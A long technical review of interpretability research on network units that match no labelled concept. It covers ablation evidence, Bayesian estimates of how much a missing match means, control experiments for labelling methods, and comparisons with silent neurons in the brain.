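Patterns are the hardest case. Most of these segmentation models learned to recognise words inside fixed phrases such as "a photo of a …", which suit a tree or a lamp much better than a kind of stripe or an arrangement of edges. In one of La Rosa and Gilpin's examples, human and machine masks led to different labels that covered different pictures. The pictures clearly shared a visual pattern, but the list had no word for it. A person could add one, as with the shop window, but the segmentation model might well fail to find the pattern.

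## What unmatched units do in the network

A network may depend on a unit that matches no concept in any library. In an ablation test, researchers set the unit's output to zero, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much worse the network performs. The test doesn't use a concept library, so it works the same way for matched and unmatched units.

### What ablation measures

The loss of accuracy over all pictures can give a very different impression from the loss on each class. If a classifier has $C$ classes with equally many test pictures, and removing a unit lowers accuracy on class $c$ by $d_c$, the overall loss is the average:

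$$d = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c d_c$$

Suppose that removing a unit lowers a scene classifier's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points and has no effect on its accuracy on the other 364 classes. Overall accuracy falls by 50/365, or about 0.14 points, which makes the unit seem useless.

Ablation can also miss a unit's role if another unit duplicates it. Suppose a network needs at least one of two bed detectors to recognise bedrooms, and scores 10 points lower on that class when both are removed. Removing only one doesn't change the score. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes Neuron Shapley, a remedy by Ghorbani and Zou. It estimates how much each unit adds to performance on average when units are added to the network in random order, so each bed detector would get 5 points.

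Instead of setting a unit's activation to zero, researchers can replace it with the value the same unit had on a different input, a method called activation patching. If the prediction changes, they attribute the change to the unit's activity, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), another survey.

### Are selective units more important?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, started a dispute about whether the units that people find easiest to understand are the ones a network needs. They measured how strongly each unit prefers one class:

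$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

Here $\mu_{max}$ is the unit's average activity on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-max}$ is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit equally active for all classes.

When units were removed one at a time from a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Early layers produced most of that negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, selective units were also no more important than others.

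In *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) conclude more broadly that "cat neurons" are no more important than neurons with confusing activity. If so, confusing activity is not a good reason to dismiss a unit.

But class selectivity doesn't measure whether a unit matches a concept. Suppose a unit in a CIFAR-10 network responds to fur, so it is equally active for cats, dogs, deer and horses and inactive for the other six classes. Its average activity over the nine classes other than cats is a third of its activity on cats, which gives it a selectivity of 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats scores 1, although a concept library could name both patterns. Morcos and colleagues say that they did not measure selectivity for features and that their results might not carry over to it.

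*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes an experiment by Ukita in which removing units that strongly preferred edges at one angle reduced accuracy more than removing units with a weaker preference. Broden has no labels for angles, so matching units to its labels could not identify the property that made these units important.

The same paper attributes some of the conflicting results to single-unit ablation, because redundancy can hide a unit's role. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a penalty for class selectivity during training instead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that networks did not need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes made them worse. However, the networks trained with the penalty might still have had units that respond to fur or wheels rather than to a single class.

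### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment and measured accuracy for each class. One unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on places responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

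In the three plotted layers, removing any single unit lowered overall accuracy by less than 1%. In the last convolutional layer, though, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. Network Dissection found no matching concept for about 61% of the units in a comparable layer, so some of these damaging units probably had no match. The overlap could be small, because the figures come from different studies and "more than half" may mean barely more.

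The largest of 365 per-class losses will usually be above zero even for a unit with no special role. Zhou and colleagues therefore ablated randomly rotated directions for comparison. The largest losses were smaller for those directions than for units, so the concentration of losses on particular classes is a real property of the units.

They also compared each unit's highest IoU with the damage caused by removing it. Removing units that matched a concept poorly tended to cause larger overall losses, while removing units that matched one well tended to cause larger losses on a single class. IoU was less strongly linked to single-class damage than class selectivity was. They suggest that units aligned with a concept contribute to many classes, as a bed unit might to bedrooms, hotel rooms and youth hostels.

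The total size of a unit's incoming weights predicted both kinds of damage, so researchers can find good candidates for important units without labels.

A unit's IoU scores give some indication of what it is for. Zhou and colleagues built a simple classifier to predict which class removing a unit would harm most. They trained it on three AlexNets and tested it on the 512 units in the last convolutional layers of two others. Given each unit's IoU with every concept, it was right for 198 units (38.67%). It did about as well when given class selectivity (195 units) or a similar measure, class correlation (196).

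Always guessing the same one of the 365 classes would usually be far less accurate than the classifier. The classifier also received every IoU score, including those below 0.04, so an unmatched unit's low scores may carry information about its role. However, the published accuracy does not separate matched from unmatched units.

The clearest evidence that unmatched units are useful comes from another AlexNet, which Zhou and colleagues trained with dropout on its last convolutional layer. Dropout switches off a random half of the layer's units in each batch of training pictures. Far fewer units in that layer then matched a concept, and removing any one unit did much less damage to the class it affected most. Yet the network's accuracy was only 2% lower. All the information AlexNet uses for its predictions must pass through this layer, so unmatched units probably carried much of it.

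### A second result from VGG-16

In 2020, Bau and colleagues reported what looks like the opposite relationship between IoU and importance. They removed units from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 and measured the network's balanced accuracy at telling each scene class from all the others, on which guessing scores 50%. The results for "ski resort" were:

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski-resort accuracy | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
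|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | Not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowers the network's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points, which is 55% of its 31.4-point margin over guessing. Removing the top twenty eliminates 89% of that margin. The units were ranked on training images and the loss was measured on new ones, so the ranking does not just reflect chance features of the test set.

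Other classes showed the same pattern. Removing the twenty most important units for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6%.

The number of classes for which each unit was among the four most important was then counted. Units with higher counts matched concepts better, and units that were important to one class or none had lower IoU scores. The average count was nearly three, since four units for each of 365 classes makes 1,460 places shared among 512 units.

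This makes poorly matched units look less useful, whereas the AlexNet result made them look more important overall. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | AlexNet, 2018 | VGG-16, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept masks | Drawn by people | Drawn by a segmentation model |
| Measure of importance | Size of the accuracy loss | Number of classes with the unit in the top four |
| Units with higher IoU | Smaller overall loss, larger loss on one class | Important to more classes |

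The difference in how importance is measured could by itself explain the conflict. Suppose that removing unit A lowers accuracy by 10 points on each of ten classes, and removing unit B lowers it by half a point on each of the 365 classes. Unit A may be among the top four units for ten classes, but removing it lowers overall accuracy by only 100/365, or about 0.27 points. Removing unit B lowers overall accuracy by 0.5 points, although B is not in the top four for any class. If matched units tend to resemble A and unmatched units tend to resemble B, both published results can be right.

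The AlexNet correlations seem to combine units from all layers, which may also have affected the results. Morcos and colleagues found that removing early units did more damage than removing late ones. Early units also match concepts less often, so low IoU could go with large overall losses even if the two were unrelated within each layer. The VGG-16 result avoids this problem because it concerns a single layer.

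Neither result supports treating unmatched units as idle. A unit that is important to only one class still has a role, and a unit that is never among the four most important for any class could rank fifth for many. But the VGG-16 figures suggest that poorly matched units are less often among the few units a class depends on most.

Comparisons between whole networks are less helpful for finding out what unmatched units do. *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability* (2025) found that representations which support better classification are also easier to interpret, but each network could still contain important unmatched units. Morcos and colleagues had also cautioned that the larger and deeper networks in an earlier comparison by Bau, Zhou and colleagues may have more concept units simply because they have more units and layers.

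### Working out a role from the connections

Ablation shows that a unit matters but not what it contributes. For some units in InceptionV1, researchers worked out what each one contributes by looking at the units that feed into it and the units it feeds.

Curve detectors are the best-known example. According to *Curve Detectors*, they collectively cover every orientation, and they fire at about 10% of positions. Network Dissection's threshold would keep at most a twentieth of those positions. Nobody trained the network to find curves, and Broden has no label for curves.

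*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units with a less familiar role. They respond where fine detail on one side of a line meets a smooth area on the other, as when a hummingbird's feathers stand out against a blurred background. The researchers established this in several steps:

1. They generated pictures that activated each unit as strongly as possible, starting from random noise. All the pictures had fine detail on one side and little on the other.
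2. They checked the photographs that activated the units most, and found the same contrast in very different objects.
3. They made artificial patterns and varied the angle and the difference in detail. Each unit preferred a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle.
4. They examined the incoming connections. The strongest came from two groups of earlier units, one for fine textures and one for smooth textures. Where one group excited a detector, the other inhibited it.
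5. They followed the outgoing connections. Of the twenty units in the next layer with the strongest connections to these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

The later boundary detectors often respond regardless of which side has the fine detail. One that detects vertical boundaries responds to a change in either direction. This makes sense if its function is to find where one object ends and another begins.

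None of these steps needed a concept library, although people still had to recognise what the pictures had in common. The first three show what makes the units fire, and the last two show how the network builds and uses them. Similar units also occur about a third of the way through AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

The connections do not show how much accuracy the network would lose without these units. A strong connection has little effect if the units at either end rarely fire, and the network might compensate by using other evidence for boundaries, such as a change of colour. Ablating all fifteen units together would help measure this loss.

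Many other early units are harder to explain. Researchers devoted a whole article to some of the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1, and only a few minutes to others. Some families of units are probably just convenient groupings. Many units in the fifth layer have no simple description, including some that seem to be early steps toward detecting animals' body parts but still respond to many other things.

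An early unit can also get a misleading label instead of no label. Network Dissection associates one unit in the fifth layer most closely with cats, though the unit seems to detect whiskers that point left. It also weakly associates several apparent curve and boundary detectors in that layer with objects that such an early layer probably could not recognise.

Some unexplained units may make sense only as part of a group. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found that at least some units that researchers could not interpret help represent interpretable features. These include curve detectors that nobody had found by looking at single units.

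### When does a unit represent a concept?

Freiesleben sets two conditions for a unit to represent a concept. The first is coactivation, meaning that the unit fires with the concept. The second is functional role, meaning that removing or altering the unit takes away or changes what the concept does in the prediction. IoU addresses only coactivation, as does the test in which Zaigrajew and colleagues edited a volcano out of a photograph and a unit stopped firing. Ablating the unit would show whether the network needs it to recognise volcanoes, which is evidence about its functional role.

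Freiesleben finds the AlexNet ablations unconvincing. He puts the average loss on a class at around 8% and treats the 50% loss as one extreme case. He expects removing all 37 of a ResNet's airplane units would probably have little effect on its ability to detect airplanes.

The results for groups of units make that prediction doubtful. In AlexNet, removing the five most important units for a class lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units had a negligible effect. In VGG-16, removing the twenty most important units reduced accuracy to near chance. However, the researchers chose these units because removing them hurt accuracy, not because they shared a label.

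Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches and removed the twenty units with the highest IoU for the label "tree". The area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows that the trees had hidden. As a group, these units satisfy both of Freiesleben's conditions, though nearly half of the tree pixels remained.

How much of a concept's role must disappear when a unit is removed is a matter of judgement. The second condition requires only that removal take away or change the role, and the AlexNet bed unit seems to meet it. Freiesleben's closing challenge is stricter, because removal must destroy the role. If a network had several bed detectors, each would fail the stricter test, even if all of them represented beds.

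The conditions are harder to apply to an unmatched unit. Suppose removing one lowers the network's accuracy on pantries by 12 points. The unit clearly matters, but it might detect shelves, jars or any row of repeated shapes. Someone has to propose a concept before an experiment can show whether detecting that concept is the unit's function.

Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it effectively, so it need not already be in a dictionary. By that standard, the contrast between fine and smooth areas was a human concept by the time researchers described the units that detect it. Photographers already had a word for something close to it, "bokeh", which refers to the look of an out-of-focus background.

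### Choosing units by their effect

Researchers can also identify the units that matter most before asking what they represent. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) takes the first of these steps in language models. It selects the 0.1% of neurons with the greatest estimated effect on one task, replaces their values with those from a different input, and measures the loss of accuracy on other tasks. This can show which tasks share neurons without requiring labels for the neurons.

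Some neurons have a precise role that no collection of photographs could reveal. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku puzzles and found neurons tied to individual cells where only one digit is possible. In 1,000 positions with two such cells, the researchers set the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill to their average values. The probability of the correct digit in that cell fell by 0.59, and its score before conversion to a probability fell by 11.4. The score for the other cell rose by only 0.66. The neurons therefore affect one particular move and very little else.

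These results are not directly comparable with those for AlexNet and VGG-16, because those experiments set activations to zero instead of their average. Morcos and colleagues found that using the average did more damage than using zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. The Sudoku result is still good evidence of a specific role, because the second cell is a control within the same puzzle.

A unit can also matter because it makes the output worse. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) took about ten minutes to pick out, from the 512 units in one layer of an image generator, twenty whose most activating pictures had obvious flaws. Removing these units lowered the standard measure of difference between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing twenty random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals in 72.4% of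 comparisons, against 49.9% for the random removals.

Concept libraries have no class for distorted patches of a picture, so matching could not have identified what these units had in common. Some of the twenty may have matched an object, since they were not chosen for lacking a label. A different unit in the study had no label because it consistently fired on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, and the segmentation model had no class for them.

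In the mammogram study *DeepMiner*, two experts recognised no medical phenomenon in 15 of the classifier's 60 influential units. This is the most direct case of important units that people could not name, although other experts might have recognised more.

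## How much a missing match should count as evidence

A unit that matches nothing in a library may still respond to something people can name. How likely this is depends on how common nameable units are in the layer and how often the method overlooks one. Rough figures exist for both, so we can calculate how much a missing match should count.

### The likelihood calculation

The calculation uses three rates:

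- $c$ is the chance that the library and its images cover the concept a nameable unit responds to.
- $s$ is the chance that the score then detects that concept.
- $e$ is the false-match rate, the chance that a unit with no nameable concept matches something anyway.

A nameable unit goes unmatched with probability $1 - cs$, and a unit with no nameable concept goes unmatched with probability $1 - e$. By Bayes' rule, a missing match multiplies the odds that the unit has a nameable concept by the ratio of these two numbers:

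$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{1-cs}{1-e}$$

Suppose that $c$ is 0.5, $s$ is 0.7 and $e$ is 0.1. People could name 76% of the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so before anyone looks for a match, the odds that a unit is nameable are 0.76/0.24, or 3.17. The ratio is 0.65/0.90, or 0.72, which lowers the odds to 2.29. The missing match therefore lowers the probability that the unit is nameable from 0.76 to about 0.70, a drop of only six percentage points.

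The table keeps the same prior and false-match rate and varies $cs$, the share of nameable units that the method detects.

| Share of nameable units detected ($cs$) | Chance that an unmatched unit is nameable |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 |

An unmatched unit is more likely than not to be nameable until $cs$ reaches about 0.72, which requires $c$ and $s$ to both be around 0.85. If the method detects nameable units no more often than it produces false matches, a missing match is no evidence that the unit can't be named.

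The formula leaves out the possibility that a nameable unit whose concept goes undetected matches a wrong concept instead. If this happens at the same false-match rate $e$, that rate cancels out, the ratio is $1 - cs$, and the answer in the worked case is 0.67 instead of 0.70.

The rates also differ between units. $c$ is close to 1 for a unit that responds to dogs and 0 for a curve detector. For some units, $s$ is 0 whatever the library contains. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes neurons that encode the absence of a concept, including one that encodes the presence of left-to-right movement and the absence of right-to-left movement. A unit that fired only where there was no dog would never overlap with the "dog" mask, even though "no dog" would describe it accurately.

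### The calculation with AlexNet's ratings

The Mechanical Turk ratings of AlexNet's units allow a version of the calculation with measured numbers. For each layer, they give the number of units people could name and the share of those units for which raters accepted the library's label. Suppose that every unit people could not name also lacks a good label. The nameable share of the units without a good label is then:

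| Layer | Nameable units with a poor label | Units people could not name | Nameable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36 | 39 | 48% |
| conv2 | 55 | 130 | 30% |
| conv3 | 114 | 137 | 45% |
| conv4 | 106 | 126 | 46% |
| conv5 | 56 | 62 | 48% |

A poor label lowers the odds that a unit is nameable to about 0.9 in both the first layer, conv1, and the last, conv5. In conv1, the odds start at only 1.46, but a poor label is weak evidence because raters rejected 63% of the library's labels for nameable units. The odds start higher in conv5, at 3.13, but a poor label is stronger evidence there because raters rejected only 29% of such labels.

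These figures assume that the library has no good label for any unit that people could not name. This is a guess, because Bau and colleagues reported ratings of the library's labels only for units that people could name. If raters would have accepted the labels for a tenth of the other units, the nameable share would rise to about 50% in both layers. The figures also count a unit as nameable only if the raters in that study agreed on a phrase for it. The true number of nameable units is probably higher, since the neuron for V shapes went for years without a good description.

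The most important assumption concerns what counts as a failure, because a poor label and an IoU below 0.04 are different failures. Raters can reject a label that scores 0.06 and accept one that scores 0.03. People could name at least 95 of the 157 unmatched units in conv5 (61%), so a missing match in this layer lowers the chance that a unit is nameable from 76% to no less than 61%, a smaller drop than a poor label causes.

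In newer methods, too, a score below the cut-off is weak evidence. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, had two evaluators judge the labels of 500 randomly chosen units. A label scored 1 if it described most of the ten most activating images, 0.5 if it described around half of them or was slightly off, and 0 otherwise. The labels averaged 0.655. Oikarinen and Weng chose their similarity cut-off of 0.16 so that the units above it averaged at least 0.75. The units below it still averaged 0.53.

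They nevertheless call the units below the cut-off "uninterpretable", which is the source of the estimate that 20 to 30% of units have no simple description. That estimate counts units with low similarity scores, even though people had found many of those units' labels at least partly right. Dorszewski and colleagues use their own cut-off more cautiously, to select labels they can trust for further analysis, which doesn't require any claim about the units they leave out.

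### When an absence is informative

A missing match is much better evidence when the claim concerns one well-covered concept and the method finds that concept elsewhere. In the best example from the 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues used Broden to label the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet that had learned to add colour to grey photographs, and found almost no colour units.

Broden covers the eleven basic colours thoroughly, with an average of 59,250 images each, so $c$ is essentially 1. The method also finds colour units in other networks, such as AlexNets trained to classify photographs, where colours and textures dominate the first two layers. We can therefore rule out the explanation that the library lacked a label for what the units detected.

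The claim also concerns a whole layer, which makes the evidence stronger than for any single unit. If a layer has $n$ colour units and the method detects each with probability $s$, the chance that it misses all of them is

$$(1-s)^n$$

The chance $s$ of matching a colour unit may well be low, because a unit that fires at 0.5% of positions can score at most about 0.055 for an average colour. If $s$ is 0.3, a single unmatched unit could easily be a colour unit, but the chance of missing all ten of ten colour units is only about 0.03. This calculation treats the misses as independent, which isn't quite right. If a colour covers too many pixels for any unit to match it, the method misses every unit for that colour.

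The network could have learned colour units even though it never received any colour. Its task was to predict colour, so it could have learned a unit for things that are usually green, such as leaves and lawns, and that unit might have matched "green" in Broden's photographs. Bau and colleagues found mostly texture units instead, and suggest that recognising textures may be enough to colour a photograph. They hypothesise more generally that units represent the concepts a network needs for its task. The absence of colour units is consistent with this, but the network could still represent colours in combinations of units or in later layers.

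Another result from the same paper shows that a missing match can be hard to interpret even when the library and the images stay the same. An AlexNet trained with batch normalisation, a common step that rescales a layer's activity during training, had far fewer matches than the standard version but slightly higher accuracy (50.5% compared with 50.0%). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the layer's axes, which would spread concepts over several units. If so, the network may have learned much the same concepts, and the drop in matches would reflect a change in $s$.

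For the second result, Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's final fully connected layers and tripled the units in its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768. Many more units matched a concept, and the number of distinct concepts also rose, but it hardly increased further with 1,024 or 2,048 units. Bau and colleagues suggest that AlexNet may be unable to separate any more concepts, or that more concepts may not help it recognise scenes. A third possibility is that the larger layers did learn more concepts, such as finer distinctions between kinds of window, but Broden had no labels for them. Labelling the wider layers again with a more detailed library would help decide between these explanations.

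### Controls with known answers

Researchers can estimate $c$ and $s$ by testing the method on units whose concept they already know. The obvious candidates are a classifier's output units, since each one corresponds to a class the classifier can predict.

Oikarinen and Weng did this with a ResNet18 trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Broden contains the exact names of 267 of the classes, or 73%, which is a rough value of $c$ for this layer. Network Dissection gave the right name to 43.8% of the 267 units for those classes, even though the library had the right word and labelled pictures for each one. CLIP-Dissect was right for 58.1% with the same pictures and word list, so some of Network Dissection's errors must come from its scoring rule.

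The threshold is a likely reason, as it was for ImageNet's output units. The top 0.5% of Broden's roughly 60,000 pictures is about 300 pictures, but the average scene in Broden has only 38. Units in the middle of a network have a different problem with the threshold, so 43.8% is not a good estimate of $s$ for them. The 43.8% figure also counts only correct names, and some of the wrong names may have been close or may have scored above 0.04.

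#### Taking away the right name

Another control is to delete a known unit's label from the library and see which label the method assigns instead. Oikarinen and Weng ran a version of this test on CLIP-Dissect, using the output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They kept the pictures the same and changed the list of words. The table shows how close the chosen labels were in meaning to the true names, as measured by a language model, where 1 means the names are identical.

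| Words available | Average similarity to the true name |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's 1,000 class names | 0.97 |
| 20,000 common English words | 0.53 |
| 10,000 common English words | 0.47 |
| 3,000 common English words | 0.42 |
| Broden's concepts | 0.42 |

When the list included the right names, the method chose exactly the right one for 95% of the units. With the other lists, it still gave every unit a label, though usually a much worse one. A reader who saw only the labels could not tell that the best names were missing.

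The same test on Network Dissection would show how often a missing concept leaves a unit unmatched and how often it leads to a wrong match. Suppose researchers delete the correct labels of 100 units, and 40 of those units then match something else. If 40% of all nameable units whose concept the method fails to detect also match something else, the chance that a nameable unit goes unmatched falls from 0.65 to 0.65 × 0.6, or 0.39. In the worked case, the chance that an unmatched unit is nameable then falls from 0.70 to 0.58.

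A missing match is better evidence when the method tends to give wrong labels, because fewer nameable units go unmatched. However, the labels of matched units are then less reliable.

#### Taking away the right pictures

Oikarinen and Weng also varied the pictures while keeping ImageNet's class names as the word list. CLIP-Dissect named 95.0% of the output units correctly with ImageNet's validation pictures, 70.5% with Broden's, and 46.2% with CIFAR-100's, which are small photographs in 100 classes.

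Using pictures from CIFAR-100, which has none of dogs or birds, CLIP-Dissect still found the right breed for 46 of the 118 units that detect dog breeds and the right species for 22 of the 59 that detect birds. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because these share something with herons that both the units and the labelling model pick up. Network Dissection could not have done this, because a concept that appears in none of the pictures always has an IoU of zero. How much a missing concept matters therefore depends on the method as well as the library.

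#### Trying a second library

Output units may be a poor guide to units in the middle of a network, where nobody knows in advance what each unit represents. A second library gives some information about the middle units. For example, the counts of matched units in the video network from *Multi-Moments in Time* give a rough value for $cs$.

Broden alone matched 1,351 units, the action library alone matched 1,995, and the two together matched 2,023. If the combined library matched every unit that either one did, 1,323 units matched in both. In that case, Broden matched about 66% of the units that the action library matched. This figure would overestimate Broden's coverage if some units are easy for any library to match, and it depends on the action labels being right.

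Adding one word at a time, as La Rosa and Gilpin did with "shop window", is a cheaper version of the same control.

#### Measuring false matches

The simplest way to estimate $e$ is to label an untrained network of the same design. Its units have learned nothing, so most of their matches are accidental. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) includes this control. It tests whether a network trained on about 200 hours of head-camera video from one small child, and transcripts of what the parents said, had learned to recognise objects that the parents never named.

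Ke and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect with a list of 30,427 words and counted how many of 200 object classes became the label of at least one neuron. The trained network covered just under 50% of the classes, and a copy with random weights covered around 28%. More than half of the trained network's coverage could therefore be accidental, which is why the control is necessary. CLIP-Dissect gives every neuron a label, so a large network will use many different words even if its neurons represent nothing in particular. The 28% is a share of classes, not units, so it isn't an estimate of $e$.

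Ke and colleagues checked the labels by testing whether a neuron responded more strongly to a picture of what its label named than to three pictures of other things. One of these labels was "rug", a word the parents had never used. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also check labels after choosing them. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the most activating pictures suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The first had an activation rate of 0.98 and the second only 0.26, so the second label was probably wrong.

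These checks work best on new data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend never evaluating an explanation on the inputs used to find it, because a label that fits those inputs by accident will fit them again.

### A fixed inventory for a code model

Nobody can list every visual concept, so nobody knows what fraction of them Broden covers. A programming language, however, has a finite grammar, so its concepts can be listed almost completely. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model that writes code, using an inventory of named concepts that covers nearly all of Python.

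The inventory's 206 constructs are every element of Python's grammar that appears as its own text, such as the `for` loop, and every built-in name, such as `len`. Wilam could generate test prompts for 188 of them, and 169 of those passed a check that the model reads the construct through a consistent piece of text. The rest include some of the most common constructs in Python, such as assignments, function calls and lists, because the model's tokenizer (the program that divides text into pieces) merges their symbols with neighbouring ones. The study therefore provides no evidence about whether the model has neurons for assignments.

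Wilam measures each neuron's response to a construct in several steps:

1. Generate 720 prompts in which the construct appears in its normal role, such as a working `for` loop. Names, length and surrounding code vary at the rates found in a large collection of public Python files.
2. Generate another 720 prompts in which the same word appears in a different role, such as inside a comment or a string.
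3. Subtract the neuron's average activity on the second set from its average on the first. This removes any response to the word itself.
4. Express the difference in units of the neuron's normal variation on ordinary code at the same kind of position.
5. Repeat everything with a second draw of prompts to see how much the result changes.

The 5% of neurons with the largest values, which is 7,373 of the model's 147,456, are the construct's carriers.

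Before reading the results, Wilam runs nine checks. Two test whether the method is fit to use on the model at all. One shuffles the labels of the two sets of prompts, and the other compares two halves of the same set, so neither should produce a real response. For the 31 constructs tested, the real responses were typically 11 to 13 times as large as the 95th percentile of these artificial ones. The other seven checks limit what a researcher can claim. For example, changing the mix of prompts altered the results by more than twice as much as drawing new prompts from the same mix, so the list of carriers holds only for the mix that Wilam chose.

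Wilam also applied the method to untrained copies of the model. The carriers from the two draws of prompts overlapped by 28% in an untrained copy and by 84% at the first training checkpoint. Chance would give 5%. The 28% overlap comes entirely from the prompts and the design of the model, so it is not evidence of neurons that carry a concept.

Wilam cautions that a neuron that is not among any construct's carriers may carry something the prompts do not contain. This is a real possibility because the method can only test concepts that somebody has already named, and the prompts contain only Python, while the model learned from 607 programming languages. A neuron that never responds to a Python construct might respond to SQL queries, for example.

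The 5% rule limits the conclusion further because a neuron just outside the top 5% for several constructs belongs to none of their carrier sets, although it may respond to all of them. The rule also fixes the number of carriers for each construct, regardless of how many neurons respond strongly to it. If the carriers of the 169 constructs were spread at random, only about 25 neurons in the model would belong to no set. The real number is probably higher, since the carriers of `for` loops, at least, tend to be neurons that carry many constructs.

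Even a complete grammar can divide a language more coarsely or more finely than the model does. Python uses the word `for` both in loops and in comprehensions, which build a list in a single line. The neurons that carry these two uses overlap by only about a quarter, compared with 87% for two samples of the same loop construct. An inventory with a single entry for `for` would have mixed two largely different groups of neurons. So with a complete list of a language's constructs, coverage is known only for that list, not for the distinctions the model makes.

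### Silent cells in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar question when a cell in the visual system responds to none of the pictures they show. Su and El-Shamayleh (2026), in *Optotagging in primate cortex uncovers excitatory and inhibitory neuron specializations*, recorded 119 cells in V4, an area of the macaque brain that processes shapes. They had made selected cells sensitive to light, so they could identify these cells with a laser whether or not they responded to pictures. Earlier studies tended to adjust the pictures to suit each cell, and probably missed many cells that respond to no pictures.

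In preliminary tests with bars, spots, gratings and simple shapes, 62% of the excitatory cells, which make other cells more active, responded to at least some of the stimuli. Only 38% of the inhibitory cells, which make other cells less active, did so. The remaining 62% of the inhibitory cells included some that had not been tested. Among those classed as fast-spiking, 26% responded, 57% did not, and 17% were untested. Counting the untested cells as silent would have exaggerated the share that did not respond.

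Su and El-Shamayleh considered two explanations for the silent inhibitory cells. The first is that the cells might respond only to something very specific that the researchers had not shown, which is equivalent to a gap in the library. They showed a small number of inhibitory cells a wider range of stimuli, including colours, more complex shapes and real objects. The cells' strongest responses were similar for every kind of stimulus, which suggests that inhibitory cells aren't so specific.

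The second explanation is that the cells need some other input before they can respond to a picture. Su and El-Shamayleh tested this on two silent cells by adding a weak laser, which on its own produced only a low to modest response. The picture and the laser together produced far more activity than the sum of their separate responses. This shows that the explanation is possible, but two cells are too few to show how common it is.

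Other studies have found cells that a narrower set of stimuli would have missed. In *Model-based analysis of pattern motion processing in mouse primary visual cortex*, 42% of 4,088 cells responded when anaesthetised mice saw moving gratings and plaids (two overlaid gratings). Some cells responded only to the plaids, so they would have seemed silent in an experiment with gratings alone. *An Unexpected Dependence of Cortical Depth in Shaping Neural Responsiveness and Selectivity* lists other inputs that might drive silent cells in the same brain area, including ultraviolet light and signals from other senses.

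Testing highly selective cells takes many pictures. According to *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, responsive cells in that region react to only 1 to 3% of the pictures shown. A cell that responds to 2% of pictures has a 36% chance of responding to none of 50 randomly chosen ones, and a 13% chance of responding to none of 100.

An unmatched unit differs from a silent cell in that an image classifier normally gives the same output every time it processes the same picture, whereas a cell's response may depend on whether the animal is awake or running. A silent cell also gives researchers no responses to examine, while Network Dissection sets its threshold so that nearly every unit is active somewhere. Researchers can always look at the pictures that activate an unmatched unit most strongly, which is usually quicker than debating what the missing match means.

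### What to state about unmatched units

Wilam argues that a reading of neurons counts as a measurement only if it states the population of inputs, how much the result varies when the inputs are drawn again, and the evidence that the numbers come from the model. Comparisons across training also need the smallest change that the method can detect. Most of this applies equally well to a count of unmatched units. A useful report would include:

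- **The library:** how many concepts it has in each category, and how many of them have enough pictures and a suitable size to reach the cut-off at all.
- **The probe images:** where they come from, and how closely they resemble the network's training data.
- **The scores:** the threshold, the cut-off, and the best score of each unmatched unit, so that readers can tell a near miss at 0.038 from a score of 0.005.
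- **The counts:** the number of matched units in each layer, as well as the number of distinct concepts.
- **The controls:** how often the method finds the right label for units with known concepts, and how many units match in an untrained network.
- **A second look:** how many unmatched units get a label from another library, or from people who see their most activating pictures.

The last item is the most valuable because it directly measures what the likelihood calculation can only estimate, and it doesn't have to take much work. If people can name 30 out of 50 randomly chosen unmatched units, they could probably name between 46% and 74% of all the unmatched units in the layer. People should also see some pictures that activate each unit only weakly, or they may choose a name that is too broad.

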